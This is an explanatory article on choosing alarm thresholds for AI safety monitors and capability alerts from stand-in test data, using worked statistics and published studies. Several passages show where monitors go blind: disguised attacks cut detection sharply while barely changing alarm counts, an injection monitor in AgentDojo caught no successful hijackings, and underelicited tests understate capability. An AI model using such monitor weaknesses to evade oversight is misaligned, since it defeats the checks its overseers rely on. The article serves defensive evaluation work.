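# Setting alarm thresholds on proxy evaluations when the real threats differ from the test cases

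## What an alarm threshold is and why it is set on stand-in data

An alarm threshold is the score at which a safety system acts. AI developers screen chatbot conversations with software that scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks, and blocks the exchange or passes it on for a closer look if the score reaches the threshold. Developers also test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and strengthen the safeguards for the whole model if a result reaches the threshold.

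Either way, someone has to pick the threshold in advance, usually after seeing few examples of the threat the alarm is meant to detect. Real attacks are rare, and many are secret or too dangerous to stage. Developers therefore choose the threshold on a *proxy evaluation*, a dataset or test that stands in for the threat they cannot measure directly. The alarm is then used on other cases, where its error rates may be quite different from the ones the developers saw.

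### Scores and error rates

A *score* is the number that a classifier gives an interaction or a test gives a model. A higher score indicates a more threatening interaction or a more capable model. The *threshold* is the score above which the alarm sounds. Wherever it is set, some harmless cases will probably score above it and some real threats below it. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. The *detection rate*, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of real threats that set it off, and the *miss rate* is one minus the detection rate.

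*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for setting the threshold of a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into producing what it would otherwise refuse. The recipe starts with a *calibration set* of harmless prompts and a false-positive budget, say 1%. The detector scores every prompt in the set, and the threshold is the score that 99% of them do not exceed. The realised false-positive rate (FPR) is then the share of prompts the detector flags in a separate harmless set. It will match the budget, within sampling error, if the new prompts resemble those in the calibration set. Because the recipe uses no attacks, it does not control the detection rate, which depends on how many attacks score above the threshold.

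An invented example makes the quantities concrete. It is an illustration only, and real classifiers rarely produce scores this tidy. Suppose that on the proxy the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of threats follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Half the cases in the proxy are threats. A threshold of 2.33 then gives an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 75%. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other:

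| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |

Each row is an *operating point*, the pair of rates that one threshold produces on one distribution of cases. Plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 1 when every threat outscores every harmless case and 0.5 when the scores are no better than guessing. In the example, the difference between a random threat's score and a random harmless case's score has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is about 0.98.

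At a 1% FPR the same detector misses one threat in four, and at 0.1% it misses more than half, even though its AUROC sounds close to perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, averaged over all false-positive rates, including rates such as 40% at which nobody would run a chatbot filter. Tehabsim and colleagues add that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most prompts from one family of attacks when few false positives are allowed. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) argues that for monitors of image-recognition systems, a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that it is easy to find, and a good monitor with a badly chosen threshold can still leave the system unsafe.

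Two more quantities complete the vocabulary. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real threats. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the operating point:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

When half the proxy cases are threats, threats make up 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.005), or about 99%, of the alarms raised at the threshold of 2.33. That figure depends on the fifty-fifty mix, which few deployed systems will meet, and so does any conclusion an operator draws from it that nearly every alarm deserves attention.

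### Alarms for conversations and alarms for models

The more familiar use of an alarm threshold is to screen single interactions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind built detectors for requests that would help with cyberattacks. The detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that read the language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. The model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. If a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of continuing the answer.

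How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends partly on what the safeguard does when it raises one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A probe that uses little compute screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In a month-long trial on live traffic, which was large enough to measure the rates by counting, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. That would be too many if each escalation meant a refusal, but the whole system would have refused only 0.05%, or about 500 in every million.

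Alarms on whole models offer no such volume of cases. Here the "case" is a model, the score is its result on a test of dangerous capability, and the alarm is a decision to strengthen safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, provides for alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before its next full assessment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes one such alarm going off. The company now believes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended targets and without a human directing each step. That belief placed Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

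Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level. The FPR for this alarm would be the share of insufficiently capable models that set it off, and measuring the detection rate would require testing a decent number of truly dangerous models. Nobody has either set of models. The definitions still apply, but a developer has to use indirect evidence to argue for a whole-model alarm's error rates, while the operator of a conversation filter can at least count false alarms.

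In practice, a whole-model alarm can be the reason a developer adds a conversation alarm. Anthropic, for example, lists real-time classifiers among the measures it uses to meet its stricter deployment standard, along with more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline. If a capability test fails to set off the whole-model alarm when it should, the model may lack a conversation filter it needs.

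### Why developers work from stand-ins

Unlabelled live traffic can be used to estimate a conversation filter's false positive rate fairly well, but not its detection rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of exchanges between people and chatbots. Almost all such exchanges are harmless, so the refusal rate roughly equals the false positive rate. But an attack that scores below the threshold looks like any other conversation in the logs, so missed attacks can't be counted without labels. Kramár and colleagues therefore used short attacks curated by cybersecurity experts and long multi-turn attacks that the team generated synthetically.

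Secrecy can rule out testing on real cases. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. The agency could not share classified information about what a dangerous conversation contains, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the partners probably could not have tested on real conversations. Instead, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate synthetic test cases (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the agency checked whether the classifier's labels were right. On this set, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false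 alarms.

Whole-model alarms face a more basic obstacle because the event of interest is a catastrophe. Airlines and their regulators can set a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body of the leading AI developers, gives the lack of historical data as one reason the same approach is so difficult for AI. Most developers therefore set their thresholds on capability, which the Forum describes as an indirect proxy for risk.

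The capability must then be tested, and the test is another stand-in. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. We can expect it to do about as well on other questions from that set, but extending this prediction to real attacks means assuming that the test tasks are a good proxy for the real ones. A score on a whole-model test is therefore two steps away from the harm of concern, and an error at either step can put the threshold in the wrong place.

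Dang and colleagues observe that most research on thresholds assumes that the data a monitor sees in use will match its training data, although people install monitors partly to catch threats that nobody foresaw. Developers who had good examples of a coming threat would normally put them into the training data, so the threats left for the alarm to catch are largely ones they lacked examples of.

### How the stand-in can differ from the real thing

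An alarm's *target distribution* is the mix of harmless and threatening cases it will be used on. A proxy can differ from it in the base rate of threats, the harmless cases, and the threats themselves.

Base rates almost inevitably differ between test data and real use, because a test set with one attack in a million prompts would be useless for measuring detection. The gap can be wide, as it was for the nuclear classifier. Anthropic reports that 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct. Since there were no false alarms, the other 3.8% must all have been missed threats. If those misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts, then concerning prompts made up roughly 73% of the test set. Anthropic notes that conversations about nuclear matters of any kind are rare in real use.

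The harmless cases changed too. On live traffic, the nuclear classifier flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news, and a further review step had to clear them. False positive rates can differ widely even between two sets of exam questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder one. The rate can also be lower on real traffic than on the stand-in data. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic.

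Differences in the threats are the hardest to observe, because attackers choose their own methods and do not report them. Whole-model tests have the same problem when an attacker gets more out of a model than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An alarm set at 50% on that benchmark would have gone off in the second test but not the first. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat test results as lower bounds on capability, because a success proves that the model has the capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find it.

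Developers can often run a fuller evaluation that falls between a quick proxy and the real threat. OpenAI, for example, runs automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent changes to its models, as well as slower "deep dives" led by experts. A developer can likewise calibrate a conversation filter on a small set, then test it on a broader collection of attacks and ordinary traffic before anyone depends on it. By running both evaluations, at some expense, the developer can find out whether the trade-off seen on the proxy (the 1% and the 75% in the invented example) holds on the fuller one. There is usually no dataset for testing whether it also holds against the real threat.

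## Choosing the threshold, and how much a small sample can tell

We will assume for now that the harmless cases and threats in a proxy are just like those in real use. Even then, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each threat caught, and a few hundred test cases give only a rough idea of how any threshold will perform.

### Putting a price on each error

The most direct approach is to price the two kinds of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Write p for the base rate, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) stand for how often threats and harmless cases produce the score s. Among cases with that score, threats turn up in proportion to p × f₁(s) and harmless cases in proportion to (1 − p) × f₀(s). Staying silent costs p × f₁(s) × (cost of a miss). Raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × f₀(s) × (cost of a false alarm). The alarm should therefore sound whenever

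f₁(s) / f₀(s) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left-hand side is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more likely a threat is to produce the score than a harmless case.

With the two bell curves of the invented example, the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(3s − 4.5). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one case in 10,000 is a threat, the threshold belongs where the likelihood ratio is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. This is at a score of about 2.27, which gives a false positive rate of about 1.2% and a detection rate of 77%.

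A developer who instead puts the proxy's 50% threat rate into the formula gets a required ratio of 1/1,000 and a threshold of about −0.80, which flags 79% of harmless cases. A million real cases would contain 100 threats. The lower threshold would catch nearly all of them but raise about 789,000 false alarms. The threshold of 2.27 would raise about 11,700 false alarms and miss 23 threats, which together are as bad as about 35,000 false alarms. Having no alarm would be as bad as 100,000 false alarms, so the threshold of −0.80 is much worse than no alarm.

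Correcting for the base rate is easy for a developer who knows it, but few do, and the relative cost of a miss is a matter of judgement. In the example, a tenfold error in either number moves the threshold by 0.77. The detection rate then ends up at 49% or 93% instead of 77%, depending on the direction of the error, and the FPR at 0.12% or 6.7%. A cost rule is therefore only as good as two numbers that developers mostly have to guess, though it does make them write the guesses down. (Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error of this general kind for Google's probes.)

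Several popular statistics for choosing a threshold rest on an unstated assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Medical researchers, for example, often choose the cut-off that maximises the *Youden index*, which is the detection rate minus the FPR. The likelihood ratio equals 1 at that cut-off, so at a base rate of one in 10,000 it is the right choice only if a miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms.

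The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Precision depends on the mix of cases in the tuning set, so the threshold that maximises F1 does too. Dang and colleagues first tuned their image monitors to maximise F1, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting threshold caused the monitor to reject every case in the evaluation set. They attributed this to the imbalance between the classes in their tuning sets. To correct it, they tried duplicating cases from the rarer class and replacing F1 with the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that pass, which doesn't depend on the mix.

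### Budgets for false alarms, and minimum detection rates

Developers who can't put a number on the harm from a missed threat can still set a maximum false positive rate (FPR). They then choose the threshold with the highest detection rate that stays within that limit. Statisticians call this *Neyman-Pearson classification*, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the same idea for hypothesis testing.

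An FPR budget is convenient because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves. A threshold of 1.65 holds the FPR at 5% however common either class is. The threshold that minimises total errors drops to 0.65 when the class above it is twice as common as the other, which raises the FPR to 25.7%.

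A false-alarm budget still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is. In the invented example, a 1% budget puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio is about 12. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that threshold is optimal only if a miss is as bad as about 840 false alarms. A 0.1% budget is optimal only if a miss is as bad as about 85. A company that tightens its budget from 1% to 0.1% to spare its users some refusals is implicitly treating a miss as one-tenth as bad as before, perhaps without anyone having argued for that.

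The third option is to require a minimum detection rate and accept whatever FPR comes with it. In the example, catching 95% of threats requires a threshold of about 1.36, which gives an FPR of 8.8%. This option suits an alarm when a single miss could be catastrophic, provided the developer has enough threats to measure the detection rate.

Developers can also impose both conditions at once. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) did so when testing probes on language models and on *agents* (models that carry out tasks with tools). Before examining any operating points, Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% under false-alarm budgets of both 5% and 10%. On a set of high-stakes prompts, a monitor that combined a probe with a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% at the 5% budget and 74% at the 10% budget. On a second task, predicting whether a model would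 refuse a request, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% and 78%. Moving the threshold far enough to reach 80% would exceed the false-alarm budgets, so those monitors need scores that better separate positive cases from negative ones.

A false-alarm budget is probably the best default of the three rules for a conversation filter. Harmless traffic is plentiful, so the developer can check whether the filter stays within the budget, whereas the other two rules depend on a base rate or a sample of threats. The developer should still work out what trade-off between false alarms and missed threats the budget implies, since this is easy to do and the trade-off may be hard to defend.

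### How many harmless cases a budget needs

The common method sets the threshold so that the false positive rate (FPR) on the harmless calibration cases just meets the limit. The true FPR then exceeds the limit about half the time, even when the new cases come from the same source. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each from two known bell curves and set a threshold on each dataset for a limit of 5%. Knowing the curves let them compute the true FPR, which was below 5% for only about half the thresholds. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Both methods set the estimated rate at the limit without a safety margin, so by chance the true rate is above the limit about as often as below it.

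Tong and colleagues' remedy is to aim lower, by an amount that depends on the number of cases. The simplest version takes n harmless cases that played no part in training the classifier and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. Let a be the budget. Some score exists that exactly a share a of all harmless cases exceed, and the threshold breaks the budget only if all n cases fall below that score. Each case does so with probability 1 − a, so the chance of breaking the budget is (1 − a)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below d, the developer needs

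n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a)

For a budget of 5% and a confidence of 95% (so d = 0.05), this comes to 59 harmless cases. With more cases, the threshold can be set below the top score. For a 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest score for a monitor with 100 independent harmless cases, and the twelfth-highest for another with 372. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of promise with a weaker one, which keeps the FPR within budget *on average* over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The procedure adds one imaginary false alarm to the count before comparing it with the budget. The requirement becomes (false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a, and the minimum number of cases falls to about a third:

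| False-alarm budget | Fewest harmless cases, budget kept on average | Fewest harmless cases, budget kept with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Because a developer deploys only one threshold, the average false-alarm rate can hide the risk of going over budget. A developer who aims for a 1% rate by setting the threshold at the highest of 99 harmless scores has a 37% chance of exceeding it. Even so, a small correction can be worthwhile. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of safeguards on agents' tool calls, the correction reduced the worst-case violation rate from 2.9% to 0.8% after the safeguards had been recalibrated on new data.

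With fewer cases than the table calls for, no finite threshold can guarantee that the FPR stays within budget. Gao had 23 independent harmless cases for a monitor of web-browsing agents, but a 10% budget needs 29. The procedure therefore set the threshold at infinity, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao points out that the resulting FPR of zero should not be counted as a success.

A developer who wants more certainty about false alarms will catch fewer threats. In the invented example, a developer who knew both bell curves exactly would catch 75% of threats at a 1% FPR. One who sets the threshold at the top of 299 harmless scores will typically catch about 57%, rising to about 70% with 2,995 cases. Real data from Gao's refusal monitor show the same tradeoff. With an uncorrected threshold for a 10% FPR budget, a probe caught 81% of the refusals but had an FPR of 11.4%. With the corrected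 threshold, it caught 78% at an FPR of 8.7%.

The limit on false alarms does not guarantee that the alarm will catch anything. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee holds whatever the size of the training samples, though they affect the quality of the score and therefore the detection rate. Schirmer and colleagues used the same calibration procedure on two sets of harmful exchanges and kept false alarms under control on both. They used a classifier trained for the task on the first set and a general-purpose one on the second. With a 20% false-alarm limit, the first detected 99.5% of harmful exchanges and the second 32%, according to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the work. If a developer reports only that a filter stays within its false-alarm limit, readers can't tell how much harm it detects.

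### Ways to lose the guarantee

The calculation assumes that every calibration case is an independent draw, which is rarely true of test sets built from templates or repeated runs. Gao's browsing test contained 2,237 scored steps, but these came from attempts at a limited number of task templates, only 28 of which counted as independent harmless cases. Entering 2,237 into the formula would have suggested that the test could support a budget of almost 0.1%, when with 28 cases it could not quite support 10%.

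Repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate that users experience. If a harmless task gives a monitor ten independent chances to raise an alarm, each with a 5% FPR, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty chances it is 64%. A developer should therefore set the false-alarm budget for whatever unit an alarm interrupts, such as a whole conversation or task, and count calibration cases in the same unit.

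Wrong labels cause the opposite problem. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the standard procedure becomes too conservative when some of the labels are wrong. In the invented example, if one of the 299 supposedly harmless cases is really an attack, its high score tends to raise the threshold, and typical detection falls from 57% to about 40%. Developers who use live traffic as their harmless sample run this risk, although at a base rate of one attack in 10,000 cases, only about 3% of samples that size would contain an attack.

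A developer also can't try many thresholds and keep whichever one passes, because each attempt is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which uses a grid of 200 candidates, describes *Learn-Then-Test*, a framework that treats each candidate as a separate hypothesis and applies a stricter standard of proof to account for the number of tests. Tong and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding in advance which rank among the harmless scores will set the threshold.

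### What a few dozen threats can show

The same arithmetic applies to misses, usually with much smaller samples. Suppose an alarm catches all 50 threats in a test. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁵⁰, which is 5% when m is 5.8%. A developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the alarm misses no more than 5.8% of such threats. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than 1%, the alarm would have to catch 299 threats out of 299.

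Imperfect results are even less precise. A detector that catches 75% of threats overall will catch between 32 and 43 out of 50 in about 95% of samples, so its measured detection rate may be 64% or 86%. On a test that small, two detectors whose measured rates differ by ten points may be equally good.

According to the published figures, Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised no false alarms on roughly 80 harmless prompts. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3.7%, which on a busy service would mean flagging a huge number of harmless conversations. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because prompts that a model generates from a set of examples are unlikely to be fully independent.

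A shortage of test threats affects a minimum-detection rule most. To guarantee 95% detection with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 threats and, with exactly 59, has to set the threshold at the lowest threat score. In the invented example, that typically gives an FPR of about 23%, compared with 8.8% if the developer knew the true curves, and the extra false alarms are due to the small sample.

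The guarantee isn't achievable for whole-model alarms. Certifying even a 5% FPR would take 59 independent models known to lack the dangerous capability, and models from one developer share so much of their data and design that they hardly count as independent. Each model's test score also has sampling error. A model that would solve 55% of all tasks of some kind will solve fewer than 50 out of a random 100 about 13% of the time, and an alarm set at 50% wouldn't go off in those cases.

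### Why small errors matter most at low false-positive rates

Lowering a threshold slightly raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The ratio of the first increase to the second is the likelihood ratio, f₁(s)/f₀(s), which is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The cost rule therefore puts the threshold where the slope equals the required ratio. When threats are rare, the required ratio is high unless a miss does enough harm to offset their rarity, so the operator has to work on the steep part of the curve at the far left.

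In the invented example, the slope is about 12 at an FPR of 1%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR shifts the detection rate by more than one point. The slope is about 118 at an FPR of 0.1%, 1.5 at 5%, and about 0.14 at 20%. At 20%, an FPR error of several points barely changes the detection rate.

Small samples are least informative at this end of the curve. With 100 harmless cases, the common method for a 1% budget sets the threshold at the second-highest score. One case scores above it, so the developer observes an FPR of exactly 1%, but the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36% to 4.7%. Because the curve is so steep here, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 91%.

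*Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, used test sets that each held 1,000 human-written samples. The lowest nonzero FPR it could measure was therefore 0.1%, and it had to interpolate to report detection rates at 0.01%. In a check on 21,686 human-written texts, the interpolated and directly measured detection rates differed by at most 0.09 percentage points, which supports the interpolation. But at an FPR of 0.01%, only two of those texts can score above the threshold, so both rates still depend on a couple of unusual documents.

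### Choosing the best cut-off and reporting its accuracy

Another error is to use the same cases to choose a threshold and to report how well it works. The threshold that looks best on a sample does so partly because it suits accidents of that sample, such as a threat that happened to score just above it, and those accidents won't recur in new cases. Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, examined the size of the bias and possible remedies, and warned that the practice can make a test look more accurate than it is.

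Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect using data from real patients. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. In the full pool, the cut-off with the highest Youden index was a score of 8 or more, which identified 80.4% of people with major depression. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and picked the best cut-off in each sample.

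| Participants per sample | Range of "best" cut-offs | Average overstatement of the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

Only 17% of the 100-person samples led to the correct cut-off of 8. When Levis and colleagues instead fixed the cut-off at 8 before looking at each sample, the overstatement disappeared at every sample size. In both cases, the estimated false-positive rate stayed within about one percentage point of the true rate on average. A sample of 100 contained only about ten people with depression, so almost all the chance error was in the detection rate. An AI developer with thousands of harmless prompts and a few dozen attacks has much the same problem.

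People can also mistake chance differences between cut-offs for real differences between populations. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for their own population. Yet all of Levis and colleagues' samples came from one population, and their cut-offs still ranged from 2 to 21. If two small red-teaming exercises produce different thresholds, chance alone may explain the difference, and a developer should rule it out before concluding that the attackers have changed.

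The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its error rates on another. This is difficult when threats are scarce. Splitting 50 threats in half leaves 25 for the measurement, and catching all 25 is still consistent with a true miss rate of 11%. Levis and colleagues suggest that researchers consider methods such as bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate and subtract the optimism that comes from choosing and testing a threshold on the same cases.

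Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget saves threat data. Only harmless cases determine the threshold, so the developer can use every threat to measure detection, as long as none of them were used to train the classifier.

### Which results from a small proxy deserve trust

A small sample measures overall ranking fairly well. With the 50 threats and 100 harmless cases in the invented example, the measured AUROC would usually fall within about 0.02 of the true value of 0.98. Every threat is compared with every harmless case, which makes 5,000 comparisons, so no single odd case matters much. Estimates of the middle of the ROC curve are also fairly reliable, because the curve is flat there. It is therefore reasonable to use a small sample to discard a hopeless detector early.

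AUROC scores are a poor basis for predicting how an alarm will perform when few false alarms are allowed. Gao tested one probe on AgentDojo, an environment where instructions hidden in a tool's output try to hijack an agent. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 when judged on single attempts. Gao then set a threshold so that no more than 5% of tasks, each attempted ten times, would produce a false alarm. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which a hijacking succeeded at least once.

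Improving the ranking can make the alarm worse. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal monitor to concentrate on FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate under the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt aimed at 5% cut detection from 72% to 57%, so these results give more reason to distrust AUROC as a target than to adopt this kind of retraining.

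A small sample can also miss rare subgroups. Suppose one harmless conversation in 200 comes from a group whose work resembles an attack, such as people who test networks for a living. An alarm could flag all of their conversations and still stay within an overall false-alarm budget of 1%. A calibration set of 299 cases has a 22% chance of containing nobody from the group. Gao found a hint of such a concentration in AgentDojo, where a monitor that read only the visible text had an FPR of 2.7% overall and 14% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Those figures rest on only two false alarms, and small tests typically provide this little evidence about a subgroup.

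*Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives stronger evidence that pooling can hide problems. It compared a single budget for whole tool calls with separate budgets for the individual fields in each call. On sets of tools not used for calibration, the separate budgets held in all 24 test conditions, while the single budget held in 12. But each separate budget needs its own calibration data, so a developer who wants to protect ten groups at 1% with 95% confidence in each needs at least 299 harmless cases from each group.

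Near-duplicates can inflate test results if some land in the training data and others in the test data. In the refusal dataset, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. When Gao removed them, the combined monitor's detection rate under the 5% budget fell only from 72% to 71%. But a developer can't know in advance that the effect will be small, and checking for duplicates takes little effort.

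Sampling theory also helps identify results that chance is unlikely to explain. For AgentDojo, Gao calibrated a probe to a 10% budget on 100 independent harmless cases, which gave a 95% upper limit of 8.9% on its FPR. In testing, the probe falsely flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, a result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the more likely explanation is that the cases had changed.

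## What happens to a threshold when the cases change

The false-positive rate of Gao's probe rose well above its calibrated limit even though the threshold stayed the same. A threshold is a fixed score, so its error rates change whenever the scores of incoming cases change. Tehabsim and colleagues use the term *calibration transfer* for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate within its limit when harmless traffic changes. The detection rate also has to carry over to the new cases, and either rate can fail to do so while the other succeeds.

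### Three changes to the invented example

The alarm in the invented example has a threshold of 2.33, which gives an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 75%. Suppose only the base rate changes, from half of all cases on the proxy to one in 10,000 in real use. Both rates stay the same, because the FPR is calculated only over harmless cases and the detection rate only over threats. A million cases in real use contain 100 threats. The alarm catches 75 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless cases, so the share of alarms that are real falls from 99% on the proxy to about 0.7%, or one in 134.

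If harmless cases score 0.5 higher in real use, perhaps because the product attracts programmers who often discuss security, the share scoring above 2.33 rises from 1% to 3.4%. The same shift raises a lower FPR by a larger factor, because a bell curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre. It multiplies a 5% FPR by 2.5, a 0.1% FPR by almost 5 and a 0.01% FPR by more than 6.

Finally, if real attackers disguise their requests better than the testers did, and the mean threat score drops from 3 to 2 as a result, detection falls from 75% to 37%.

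| Change from the proxy | FPR | Detection rate | Real alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (half the cases are threats) | 1% | 75% | 375,000 | 5,000 |
| Threats are 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 75% | 75 | 10,000 |
| Same, and harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 75 | 34,000 |
| Same, but only threat scores change, falling by 1 | 1% | 37% | 37 | 10,000 |
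| All three changes | 3.4% | 37% | 37 | 34,000 |

With all three changes, about one alarm in 900 is real. Raising the threshold to 2.83 would bring the false positive rate back to 1%, but detection would fall to 20%.

The operator would soon notice the rise in harmless scores, because it more than triples the number of alarms. The fall in threat scores would be much harder to notice, even though it cuts the detection rate by about half. It reduces the total only from about 10,074 alarms per million cases to 10,036, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 100.

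### When a new base rate leaves the ROC curve alone

The first calculation assumed that threats become rarer without changing in kind. Two pairs of computer scientists disagreed in print about how safe that assumption is. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that an ROC curve may not predict performance under a new base rate if the classes contain causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or if the class depends causally on the attributes the classifier uses.

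Their example of the second situation is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the day is free. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all days are pleasant, half are free, and the two are independent. A crude classifier predicts golf on every free day. It catches every golfing day, but it also flags the quarter of all days that are free and unpleasant. Three quarters of days have no golf, so the FPR is 33%. If only one day in ten is pleasant, golfing days fall from 25% to 5% of the total. The same classifier's FPR then rises to 47%, because a larger share of the days without golf are free and unpleasant.

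Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this but replied that in many problems the class causes the attributes. An infection causes fever and coughing. More people are infected in an epidemic, but an infected person should have the same symptoms as before unless the organism mutates. In a factory that makes fluorescent tubes, ageing heaters may produce more defective coatings without changing what a defect looks like. In both examples the base rate changes and the ROC curve stays the same. Fawcett and Flach did not claim to know which kind of problem is more common.

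They also described an intermediate case. Mobile-phone companies look for fraud by monitoring how customers use their accounts, which depends partly on whether the customer is a fraudster or legitimate. But legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and fraudsters may have subgroups too. If some subgroups grow faster than others, both error rates can change. This is the first of Webb and Ting's two situations, so the two sides agree on the theory and differ mainly on how often the problem occurs.

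A conversation filter resembles the fraud detector. An attacker's purpose shapes what the attacker writes, which favours Fawcett and Flach's view, but both classes have subgroups. The network testers mentioned earlier are one such subgroup and account for one in 200 harmless conversations. If the filter flags all of their conversations and 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall FPR is 1%. If the testers' share grows to one in 50, the FPR rises to 2.5%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

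The detection rate can change in the same way. Suppose the 75% in the invented example is an average over crude and careful attacks. Crude attacks make up 80% of the proxy's threats, and the alarm catches 90% of them. Careful attacks make up the other 20%, and the alarm catches 15% of them. If the proportions are reversed in real use, the detection rate falls to 30%.

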